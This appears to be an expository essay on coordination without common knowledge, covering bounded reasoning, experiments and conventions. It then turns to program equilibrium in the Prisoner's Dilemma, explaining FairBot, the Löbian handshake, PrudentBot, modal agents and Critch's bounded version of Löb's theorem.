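| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 |

For every two additional levels of reasoning, a player waits for one more message before going out. Two level-4 players meet on 95% of the days when the café is open, and two level-10 players on about 90%. A level-4 player acts the same whether their computer has sent three messages or three hundred. Only players who reason without limit never go out.

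The result depends on the level-0 rule. If level-0 players always stay at home, so do players at every other level. A limit on depth stops the induction, but it doesn't determine what the players do at that point. The players also hold false beliefs without evidence. Two level-4 players, for example, each think the other is at level 3. Lederman's answer to the same induction was that players may doubt each other's rationality at some level. Here the players have no such doubt, and they do not consider the further levels at which it could arise.

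Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues that people who reason only to a finite depth can still have something like common knowledge. In her model, they perceive other people's higher-order beliefs only coarsely, but they can have substantial higher-order beliefs about some events, because events at lower levels generate them. A public event is probably the clearest case. Every level of knowledge about it holds in the same states, so someone who has understood the first level has nothing new to work out at the hundredth. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, each level holds in a slightly different set of states, so a shallow reasoner loses track of them.

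### Ignoring the exact count

Alice might be able to follow the induction but never start it if she doesn't keep track of exactly how many confirmations there have been. People don't usually distinguish between thirty-one and thirty-two confirmations. Suppose Alice treats any count of five or more as "plenty" and goes out whenever there have been plenty.

Suppose Bob goes out whenever his computer has sent at least five messages. If Alice knows only that hers has sent five or more, there is a 99% chance that Bob's has too, so she goes out. Bob can safely know his exact count, because whenever his computer has sent five messages, hers must have sent at least five. With this arrangement, they meet on 91% of open days. But if Alice knew that hers had sent exactly five, her chance of meeting Bob would be just under one half, and she would stay at home.

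One objection is that ignoring detail helps only if each person expects the other to ignore it too. If Bob suspects that Alice is counting and will stay at home at exactly five, he should wait for six. If she expects him to wait for six, she should wait for seven, and the induction starts again. Bob can see that Alice's screen is off, but not whether she is paying attention. The players seem to need common knowledge that they are not thinking too hard, which is no easier to get than common knowledge that the café is open.

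Expectations do still matter, as this objection shows, but they need not be as exact as it suggests. An Alice who does not count messages can be quite wrong about Bob. Given five or more messages on her side, going out is worthwhile for her even if he is waiting for as many as twenty-four. Bob needs to be only two-thirds sure that Alice will go out when there have been plenty of messages, even if he thinks the alternative is that she never goes out. So the players need only something like common p-belief about each other's habits, with p a little above 2/3, rather than common knowledge of them.

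Bob may also have a good reason to expect Alice not to count. If he goes out at five or more, checking the exact number helps her only when it is exactly five. This happens about 2% of the time that her count is five or more, and staying at home then saves her about half the value of a meeting, so checking gains her about 1% of the value of a meeting on average. If checking is more trouble than that, she does better not to, and Bob can work this out without knowing anything else about her.

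A different reply is that some people never start such reasoning. If at least two-thirds of the people Bob might be meeting would go out after a few confirmations without thinking further, he can go out too without asking what they expect of him. Careful reasoners can then coordinate because enough other people are careless. But this doesn't help a group made up entirely of careful reasoners.

Even with these replies, nothing fixes where the coarse categories begin. Five is no more natural a starting point than four or eight, and a theory explains little if it lets players group the counts in whatever way makes them meet. The exact boundary matters little in this example, because Alice and Bob will still usually meet if she starts at five and he starts at ten. It would matter more if messages got lost more often. Someone who has already worked through the induction may also find it hard to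 stop counting.

### Learning from past behaviour

Reasoning may also fail to settle what to do. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, model games in the spirit of Lewis, setting out the premises and rules of inference that all the players share. Aumann's approach divides the available choices into those that players make in some state of the world and those they never make, but it doesn't represent the steps by which players find out which choices are which. In Cubitt and Sugden's models, the shared reasoning may show that a choice is rationally permissible, show that it isn't, or show neither. This seems the right description of the meeting game, where each choice is best given some expectation about the other player, so rationality alone doesn't determine which one Alice should make.

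People can base their expectations of others on past experience. If most of the people Alice has arranged to meet have turned up, she has reason to expect the next one to do so, and she doesn't have to consider what that person expects of her. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* credits Lewis with beginning the study of games that members of a population play repeatedly, which later became a central part of evolutionary game theory.

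Suppose the people of a town meet at random in pairs, and each remembers ten meetings from the previous month. Someone goes out this month if at least seven of those ten partners went out last month, which is the smallest number that reaches two-thirds. If 90% of people went out last month, about 99% will go out this month. If only 60% did, about 38% will go out this month and about 4% the month after. Nobody in the town has beliefs about anyone else's beliefs, but the town may still settle into a stable practice of meeting or of staying at home, depending on how many people went out at the start.

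Lewis would not have called either practice a convention. In his view, people follow a convention only if it is common knowledge that they all prefer to follow it provided the others do. He considered two people who coordinate because each thinks the other is acting like an automaton. Each chooses well given this belief, but the belief is false, and Lewis thought a convention should not depend on people being wrong about each other. The same could happen one level up, if each correctly thought the other was rational but wrongly thought the other took her for an automaton. He concluded that the condition has to hold at every level.

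In *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, Binmore (2008) objects that it is almost impossible for anything to become common knowledge in Aumann's sense in a large society, so there could be hardly any new conventions if they required it. *Common Knowledge and Convention* argues that evolutionary models show common knowledge is unnecessary in certain classes of games, but that the assumption may still belong in an accurate description of how social conventions work. This seems right but incomplete. Drivers would keep to the right even if each believed the others did so purely from habit. But they would probably change sides faster after an announcement if they understood one another's reasons, because habit alone gives no guidance when everyone has to change at once.

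Learning doesn't entirely avoid the problem of shared standards either. Suppose Alice and Bob have met at the harbour café on four Fridays, all sunny, and this Friday it is raining. Their past meetings fit "Fridays at the café" and "sunny Fridays at the café" equally well. They will meet if "Fridays at the café" strikes both of them as the natural pattern to continue, and a fifth meeting would strengthen that pattern. Their expectation helps create the regularity they expect, which is why people can rely on shared standards that they had little evidence for at the start.

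### What people do in experiments

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from weaker kinds of knowledge. Participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner also chose to work together. Depending on the condition, each partner heard the payoffs privately, a messenger also told them something about what the other knew, or a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other cases.

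People evidently respond to the difference between a public announcement and a few levels of knowledge about each other. The experimenters conclude that people represent common knowledge as a distinct category that justifies coordinating. This fits Lewis's account well, since listeners can easily recognise a loudspeaker announcement as a basis for common knowledge without working through any levels. But the announcement also makes each partner more confident that the other will take part. We would therefore equally expect this result if people needed only common p-belief and a message relayed by messenger left p too low.

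De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) review this and related work in *Common Knowledge, Coordination, and Strategic Mentalizing in Human Social Life*. In one set of experiments, participants in groups of two or five learned that somebody needed help from at least one volunteer, and each preferred that someone else volunteer. Their willingness to help rose and fell as the experimenters added levels of knowledge. Someone who thinks the other person doesn't know about the problem has to help, but someone who thinks the other feels obliged to help can leave it to them. One more level reverses the answer again. So people can follow a few nested levels when their choice depends on it, and they don't treat everything short of common knowledge as the same.

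Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured how many levels deep people reason about each other's rationality. Her participants played games in a ring, where each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. One player has a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland changed that player's payoffs and observed who else responded. The player just before her in the ring should respond only if she believes that this player is rational, the player before that only if she also believes that her neighbour believes it, and so on. Kneeland found that 93% of participants were rational, 71% were also confident that others were rational, 44% were also confident that others had this confidence, and 22% went at least one level further.

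These figures make the electronic mail induction seem irrelevant to most people's behaviour. Alice needs three levels of confidence in rationality to conclude that she should stay at home after her computer has sent two messages, and only about a fifth of the participants had that many. To reach the same conclusion after five hundred messages, she would need about a thousand. The limit may depend on the task, since people probably reason further in a familiar situation than with an unfamiliar table of payoffs. But it would have to be far higher for the induction to explain anyone's behaviour at high message counts.

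The remaining experiment suggests that publicity sometimes matters less than theory predicts. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had groups of people choose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough of the group chose it. The value of the risky option changed between decisions. In some sessions everyone saw the exact value, and in others each person saw a slightly different private estimate. In theory, there are many equilibria with public information but only one with private estimates, in which people take the risk only above a particular value.

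Behaviour differed only slightly between the two kinds of session. In both, people took the risk once the value was high enough, and they were about equally predictable. With public information they started taking it at somewhat lower values, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. A public value therefore helped them coordinate, but they could also coordinate with private estimates. One likely reason is that they played many rounds and could learn from earlier ones how willing the others were to take the risk. Partners making a single decision about working together could not learn this way.

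None of these experiments can show whether the participants' confidence was justified. A person who joins in after a loudspeaker announcement may be relying on a sound judgement that her partner heard it and will respond as she does, or on a habit of treating loudspeakers as reliable, and would make the same choice either way. An experimenter could distinguish the two only by making the announcement public while giving participants good evidence that their partners interpret such announcements differently. Participants following Lewis's reasoning should then hold back, while those following a habit should still join in.

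## How can two programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

People who want to meet need only enough confidence in each other, which past experience or a loudspeaker can give them. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because Alice does better by defecting, whatever Bob does. Her situation would change if Bob's choice depended on hers.

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport suggested in the 1960s that perfectly rational players would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that two such players in the same situation will make the same choice, just as two good students who work out the same sum will get the same answer. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. The argument is controversial because neither player's decision affects the other's. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this dispute by replacing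 the players with computer programs that can read each other's code, an idea he credited to Ken Binmore.

In a program game, Alice and Bob each submit a program, which reads the other's source code and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Alice and Bob still choose their programs independently, but Alice's program can now respond to Bob's. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and otherwise 3 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the subject's central concept, the program equilibrium, which is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

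### Cooperating with exact copies

The simplest cooperative program compares its opponent's source code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 0. The same is true for Alice, so the two copies are a program equilibrium. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished paper in 1984, and Howard did so independently.

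Howard wrote the program in two parts so that it could contain its own source code without needing an endless series of copies inside copies. The first part is a list of instructions, and the second is the same list in quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text, and that its second part is the same text in quotation marks. The program uses the same quotation for both checks, so it needs only one.

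Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of this program and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. With his payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, each copy scores 13 and each defector scores 9.

One could object that two identical programs are a single player, so they are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard replied that the programs could differ in everything except the subroutine they use for this game. He also pointed out that someone could write two different programs that recognise and cooperate with each other, although neither recognises itself.

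Tennenholtz proved that programs can support many other outcomes in the same way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 0 by defecting. For any pair of strategies, including random ones, that gives each player an average of at least 0, Alice and Bob can both submit a program that plays its part against an exact copy and defects against anything else. For example, in one program equilibrium Alice's program always cooperates and Bob's cooperates half the time, so she averages 0.5 and he averages 2.5. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so although reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, the players still have to expect the same equilibrium.

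They also have to submit exactly the same text. If Bob inserts an extra space in one line, the two programs differ and both defect. Howard noticed this problem. He wrote his own program in the programming language BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that these two programs would have defected against each other.

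A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing" one that also accepts similar programs. But the programmer then has to decide in advance which differences don't matter. It would be better if the program could check what its opponent does rather than how it is written. It could do this by running the opponent's code, but if both programs do so, each simulates the other simulating it, and they never finish unless something interrupts them.

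### FairBot

A program can also use a short proof to find out what another program will output without running it, just as one can prove that a sum is even without adding it up. FairBot is the program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The idea appeared on the internet forum LessWrong in 2010, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed it into a general theory.

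CooperateBot always cooperates, which is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects against it.

It is much less clear what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Alice's FairBot will cooperate if there is a proof that Bob's will, and vice versa, so it seems that proving either would first require proving the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with these definitions, because if the proofs exist, both programs will find them and cooperate, and if no proofs exist, both will defect. A proof does exist, which Levine (2026) calls deeply surprising in *Math for AI Safety*.

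### The provability box

FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that covers addition, multiplication and induction. PA can express claims about programs because a program is a string of symbols, and any string can be coded as a number. Proofs are also strings, so "there is a proof of φ in PA" is a claim about numbers too, and logicians write it as □φ.

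□φ is a sentence in the language of PA, which PA may or may not be able to prove. "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA made from outside it. Three rules connect the two.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and PA can check it.
2. PA proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ. Someone with proofs of "if φ then χ" and of φ can join them to make a proof of χ.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. In other words, PA can prove that checking a proof always works.

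The box behaves rather like K ("knows") in the partition model. The second rule corresponds to part of logical omniscience, and the third to positive introspection. But Kφ → φ always holds in that model, while □φ → φ is not among the rules here. If PA proves only truths, then every sentence of this form is true, but PA cannot prove them all. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 exactly which ones it can prove.

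**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

So PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ anyway. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Logicians can construct such a sentence for any φ, by much the same trick that let Howard's program contain its own text. Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following.

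1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the definition of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by the first rule.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by the second rule.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 3 by the second rule again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third rule.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ.
8. ψ, because line 7 is the other half of its definition.
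9. □ψ, from line 8 by the first rule.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any φ, and show that a proof of ψ could be turned into a proof of φ. Only line 7 needs the assumption. The argument resembles an old paradox in which the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese" seems to prove that the moon is made of cheese. The argument here avoids paradox because PA does not in general prove that provable sentences are true.

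### The Löbian handshake

Let A be the sentence "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B the sentence "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's". PA can prove from the source code that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
2. By the definitions of the two programs, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
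3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds it, or a shorter proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit this result, now known as the Löbian handshake, to Vladimir Slepnev.

The proof that two FairBots cooperate does not depend on what either search has already found, so neither has to wait for the other to finish, as the regress seemed to require. If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, then both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, proving this conditional is enough to prove that both cooperate.

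Mutual defection is not a second solution, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects if it fails to find one. PA cannot prove that such a search will fail. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and every search would succeed. A proof that some search fails would therefore prove that PA is consistent, and PA has no such proof unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction, written ⊥. The consistency of PA is the statement □⊥ → ⊥, and if PA proved that, it would also prove ⊥.

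The outcome therefore depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though each sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof is the argument above with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Unlike the copy-checker, FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself in a different format or programming language. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, an early draft, makes the same point about a slightly different program, which cooperates if it can prove that both programs will do the same thing. The two FairBots can even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms contain some system sufficient for the argument above. However, PA must be able to prove what the opponent's code does. If Bob hides a FairBot in code so convoluted that PA cannot prove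 it is one, the two programs may fail to cooperate.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate, so an opponent could exploit it only if PA proved something false. So FairBot is unexploitable if everything PA proves about the outputs of programs is true. A pair of FairBots is then a program equilibrium, because no opponent can get more than 2 against an unexploitable program.

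Hardly anyone doubts that PA meets this condition, but the condition is stronger than consistency. Consistency is enough if the opponent always stops, because PA can then prove what the opponent does by working through its steps. If the opponent defected, PA would prove that it defects and, being consistent, could not also prove that it cooperates.

If the opponent might search for ever, however, FairBot needs true axioms to be safe from exploitation. Suppose FairBot used PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose also that the opponent searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and cooperates only if it finds one. The new system proves that the search will succeed, so FairBot cooperates, but the search never succeeds and the opponent never cooperates. Mutual cooperation doesn't require true axioms, though. Barasz and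 colleagues note that a FairBot with this false axiom would still cooperate with one that used the opposite axiom, "PA is consistent".

In these examples, a program that never finds a proof counts as defecting. An actual program would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, and whether the programs would still cooperate under such a limit is a separate question. Barasz and colleagues do not claim that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a real one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They describe their setting as artificial, mainly because each program receives the other's code with perfect reliability.

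### Modal agents

FairBot belongs to a larger class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides what to do solely on the basis of whether certain statements are provable. The statements can concern how the opponent acts towards the agent itself or towards other, simpler modal agents. When X is FairBot and Z is its opponent, the rule is

X cooperates with Z ↔ □(Z cooperates with X).

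In general, the right-hand side can be any combination of "and", "or", "not" and boxes, provided that every statement about the opponent's action is inside a box. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, since their rules mention no actions. The copy-checker is not, because it can treat two programs with the same behaviour differently if their texts differ.

When two modal agents meet, their rules give a pair of circular equations, such as A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Circular equations don't always have exactly one solution. If each program copied the other, the equations would be A ↔ B and B ↔ A, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection would satisfy them. If the first copied the second and the second did the opposite of the first, there would be no solution. But when every action on the right-hand side is inside a box, a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution, and any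 two solutions are provably equivalent in PA, so the outcome is well defined.

The circular condition for common knowledge, X ↔ E(φ and X), could have several solutions, including a contradiction. If we replace E with □, the only solution is □φ. A contradiction is no longer a solution because PA cannot prove its own consistency.

One can find the outcome without searching for proofs by evaluating the rules on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A boxed formula is true at a world if the formula inside the box is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed formula is true there. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA cannot disprove. World 1 represents the possibility that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

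PA proves exactly the formulas of this kind that are true at every world. The program's actual behaviour is the value its formula settles on as the world numbers increase. The evaluation isn't circular, because the boxed formulas at each world depend only on the worlds below it. On this chain, Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction. If □φ → φ is true at every world, then φ is true at world 0, because □φ is automatically true there. That makes □φ true at world 1, so φ is true there too, and so on.

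A finite part of the chain is always enough to determine the outcome. A boxed formula can change from true to false as one moves up the chain, but never back. Once a step changes none of them, no later step will. If the rules contain n boxed formulas, the values at world n are therefore final. Two of the paper's authors wrote a computer program that works out such outcomes automatically.

When FairBot plays against itself, the rules are A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Both boxes are automatically true at world 0, so both programs cooperate there. That makes both boxes true at world 1, so both programs cooperate there too, and the same holds at every later world. When FairBot plays against DefectBot, its rule is still A ↔ □B, but B is false at every world. FairBot cooperates at world 0, where □B is still true, and defects from world 1 onwards.

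| World | FairBot's action against FairBot | FairBot's action against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | cooperate |
| 1 | cooperate | defect |
| 2 and above | cooperate | defect |
| Actual outcome | cooperate | defect |

The second column also shows that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but this is not provable in PA because it is false at world 0. Proving it requires PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. This axiom rules out world 0.

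### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could safely get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault, because anything that does not respond to predictions of one's behaviour can act as a CooperateBot. A cold virus, for example, could in principle mutate and make its host much sicker but usually doesn't, and the host has no reason to spread the virus in return. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post announcing the paper of the same name, LaVictoire adds that someone might care about what happens to such an opponent, but if Alice would rather cooperate with CooperateBot than exploit it, her payoffs are not those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

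Another reason, unrelated to viruses, is that CooperateBots do just as well as everyone else in a population of FairBots, so nothing stops them from becoming common. Once they are, DefectBots can exploit them.

PrudentBot avoids this fault by checking two things. It cooperates with an opponent if and only if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

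The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second check, because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

The second check needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Each defects because its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. If the second check used only PA, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and itself. With PA+1, both pass the second check, so the outcome depends only on the first check, which gives the same pair of equations as for two FairBots.

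PrudentBot's actions on the chain, and the resulting outcomes, are as follows.

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Actual outcome | Payoffs (PrudentBot, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | PrudentBot defects, CooperateBot cooperates | 3, −1 |
| DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | both defect | 0, 0 |
| FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate | 2, 2 |
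| PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate | 2, 2 |

PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's rule therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, which also provably cooperates, so the agent must cooperate with both.

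### Is any such program the best?

No program does as well as possible against every opponent. For any program Alice submits, Bob could submit one that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. This example depends on the text of Alice's program, but Barasz and colleagues also found three obstacles to a better result when all the programs are modal agents, which respond only to behaviour.

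An opponent can reward any behaviour. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 0.

A program called JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. The best response is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against JustBot, which earns 3 against JustBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact text can do this, but no modal agent can, because modal agents always treat FairBot and JustBot alike.

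The third obstacle is that each modal agent relies on a limited number of assumptions about consistency. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. WaitFairBot is a family of programs like FairBot, but proving that one of them cooperates requires a system some way up this sequence. A FairBot that searched for proofs in a strong enough system could cooperate with any given member of the family, but it would always fail to cooperate with some member that required a stronger system. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has this problem. CooperateBot doesn't have it and gets a payoff of 2 against every member of the family.

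They suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally. This seems reasonable for the first two obstacles, but a milder version of the third could easily arise. As the table shows, PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at world 1, so it takes PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Someone might sensibly write a program that cooperates only with opponents that defect against CooperateBot. If that program used PA+1 for this check, as PrudentBot does for its own check, it would defect against PrudentBot.

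Strategies in ordinary games are rarely the best reply to every opponent. Game theorists usually ask only for an equilibrium, and two PrudentBots form one. But two FairBots, a FairBot and a PrudentBot, and two DefectBots also form equilibria, so this weaker standard does not single out PrudentBot either.

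## Does cooperation by proof survive a limit on proof length?

No computer could run FairBot as it stands, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves it. A program that must eventually make a move needs a limit k on the length of the proofs it searches. Bounded FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates with it.

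Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two copies of bounded FairBot cooperate for every k above some threshold. Even this simplest case needed a new theorem. Barasz and colleagues had written in 2014 that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, and that with the right parameters all their own theorems would hold for bounded programs.

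### Why the unbounded argument fails

Let p be the sentence "bounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself", and let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of length at most k. PA can prove □ₖp → p from the source code, because bounded FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof. Löb's theorem requires a stronger premise, □p → p, which covers proofs of every length. Bounded FairBot only searches proofs of length at most k, so a longer proof would not make it cooperate.

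PA can prove the stronger premise only if the two copies cooperate anyway. A bounded search always ends, so PA can work out its result by going through every step. If the copies defect, then PA proves "not p". If PA also proved □p → p, it would prove that p has no proof, and therefore that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove unless it is inconsistent. So Löb's theorem is still true here, but it gives no new information.

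The earlier reason for ruling out mutual defection no longer holds either. When the searches were unlimited, PA could not prove that a search fails. When a search with a budget of k symbols fails, PA can prove it by listing every string of up to k symbols and checking that none is the required proof. That proof is far longer than k symbols, so neither program would find it. Mutual defection now looks like a stable possibility, in which no proof of cooperation fits within the budget.

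Most people expect this outcome. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two bounded FairBots would do, and all of them either got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a post on his website, he asks whether cooperation by proof might depend on infinite resources, much as only an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself. Several people had told him that bounded programs would cooperate too. But he recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and that claims are sometimes hard to write up because they are false. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied how long a proof must be to show that no short proof ends in a contradiction. His results did not quite apply, because bounded programs often refer to the lengths of the proofs that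 others write about them.

### Critch's theorem

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself". The parametric bounded Löb theorem states that there is a number k̂ such that

if PA proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)",

then PA proves "for every k > k̂, p(k)".

The words "there is a number k̂" stand outside both statements about what PA proves, so k̂ is a particular number that depends on p. The theorem is called parametric because it covers all budgets at once. In its general form, the premise limits proof length to f(k), where f can be any computable function that grows fast enough.

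Critch measures proof length in characters, since a proof with few lines can still be too long to fit on a computer. He assumes that the proof system is PA or something similar, and that it has the following features.

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. The usual notation of PA writes 5 as five strokes before a zero, which would make large budgets very expensive to mention.
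- It allows abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear only once.
- It can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If φ has a proof of length at most k, then the statement □ₖφ has a proof of length at most E(k), for some function E, and the system can prove that this is so.

The last of these is the rule □φ → □□φ with lengths attached, and the theorem depends on how fast E grows. For bounded FairBot, E(c log k) must eventually be much smaller than k, whatever the constant c. This holds if E is any polynomial, because k eventually outgrows every power of log k. It fails if E is exponential, because E(c log k) is then a power of k. Critch estimated that E would be linear in a well-designed system, where checking a step mostly means comparing two strings, but he did not prove it.

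The proof follows the steps of Löb's own, while keeping track of lengths. It uses two smaller budgets, m and n, which grow with k. The budget m must outgrow log k, n must outgrow E(m), and k must outgrow n. If E is linear, m can be the cube root of k, and n the square of m. The self-referring sentence is now

ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).

1. PA proves this equivalence for all k at once, with a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds a few lines in which k appears, so the cost is about log k.
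2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of length at most m. Joining that proof to the one from step 1 gives a slightly longer proof of "□ₘψ(k) → p(k)".
3. PA can check the supposed proof of ψ(k), so □ₘψ(k) has a proof of length at most E(m), which is less than n when k is large.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about m + n + log k, which is less than k when k is large.
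5. By the premise of the theorem, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short. Steps 2 to 5 have therefore shown that □ₘψ(k) → p(k), and this is what ψ(k) says.
6. PA can carry out all of this reasoning for every large k at once. So it has one proof, of some fixed length N, that ψ(k) holds for every large k. For a particular k, the length is N plus a multiple of log k.
7. When k is large enough, that total is less than m. So □ₘψ(k) is true, and by step 5 so is p(k).

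Every k above k̂ is large enough for every step of the argument. The argument works because a short proof can be about very long proofs. A budget of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 binary digits to write down, so a proof about everything a program with this budget might find can be far shorter than the budget.

To apply the theorem to bounded FairBot, let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with budget k cooperates with a copy of itself. PA can prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k from the source code, which differs between budgets only in the number k. So PA proves that the two copies cooperate for every k above k̂. Both programs always halt, so if PA is consistent, they do cooperate. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof, so a proof short enough for the budget must exist.

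Critch also covers pairs of different programs with different limits on proof length, provided that each program's limit includes some extra length when its opponent's code is long.

Bounded FairBot is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as the original FairBot. With a very small budget, it defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, because no proof is short enough. Above the threshold, two copies form a program equilibrium, as two unlimited FairBots do.

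### Could the threshold be infinite?

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) responded to the fourth version of Critch's preprint. He accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but doubted that it applied to programs anyone could run.

His objection rests on the fact that first-order axioms such as PA's cannot single out the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They also hold in nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. In such a model, an object can meet the definition of a proof even though its code is one of these extra numbers and, seen from outside the model, it has infinitely many lines. Stevens argued that k̂ might also be one of the extra numbers. The theorem would then apply only to programs with infinite budgets, and two FairBots with any ordinary budget might defect.

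This objection seems mistaken. Even in the theorem as Stevens quotes it, the words "there is a k̂" come before the claims about what PA proves. Read that way, k̂ is an ordinary number at which certain inequalities between lengths start to hold. Stevens gets a nonstandard k̂ by reinterpreting the whole theorem as a statement inside a model. But a program that searches for proofs examines actual strings of at most k characters, not objects inside a model. For any ordinary k above k̂, PA has an actual finite proof of p(k), and whatever PA proves holds in every model of PA, including the ordinary one.

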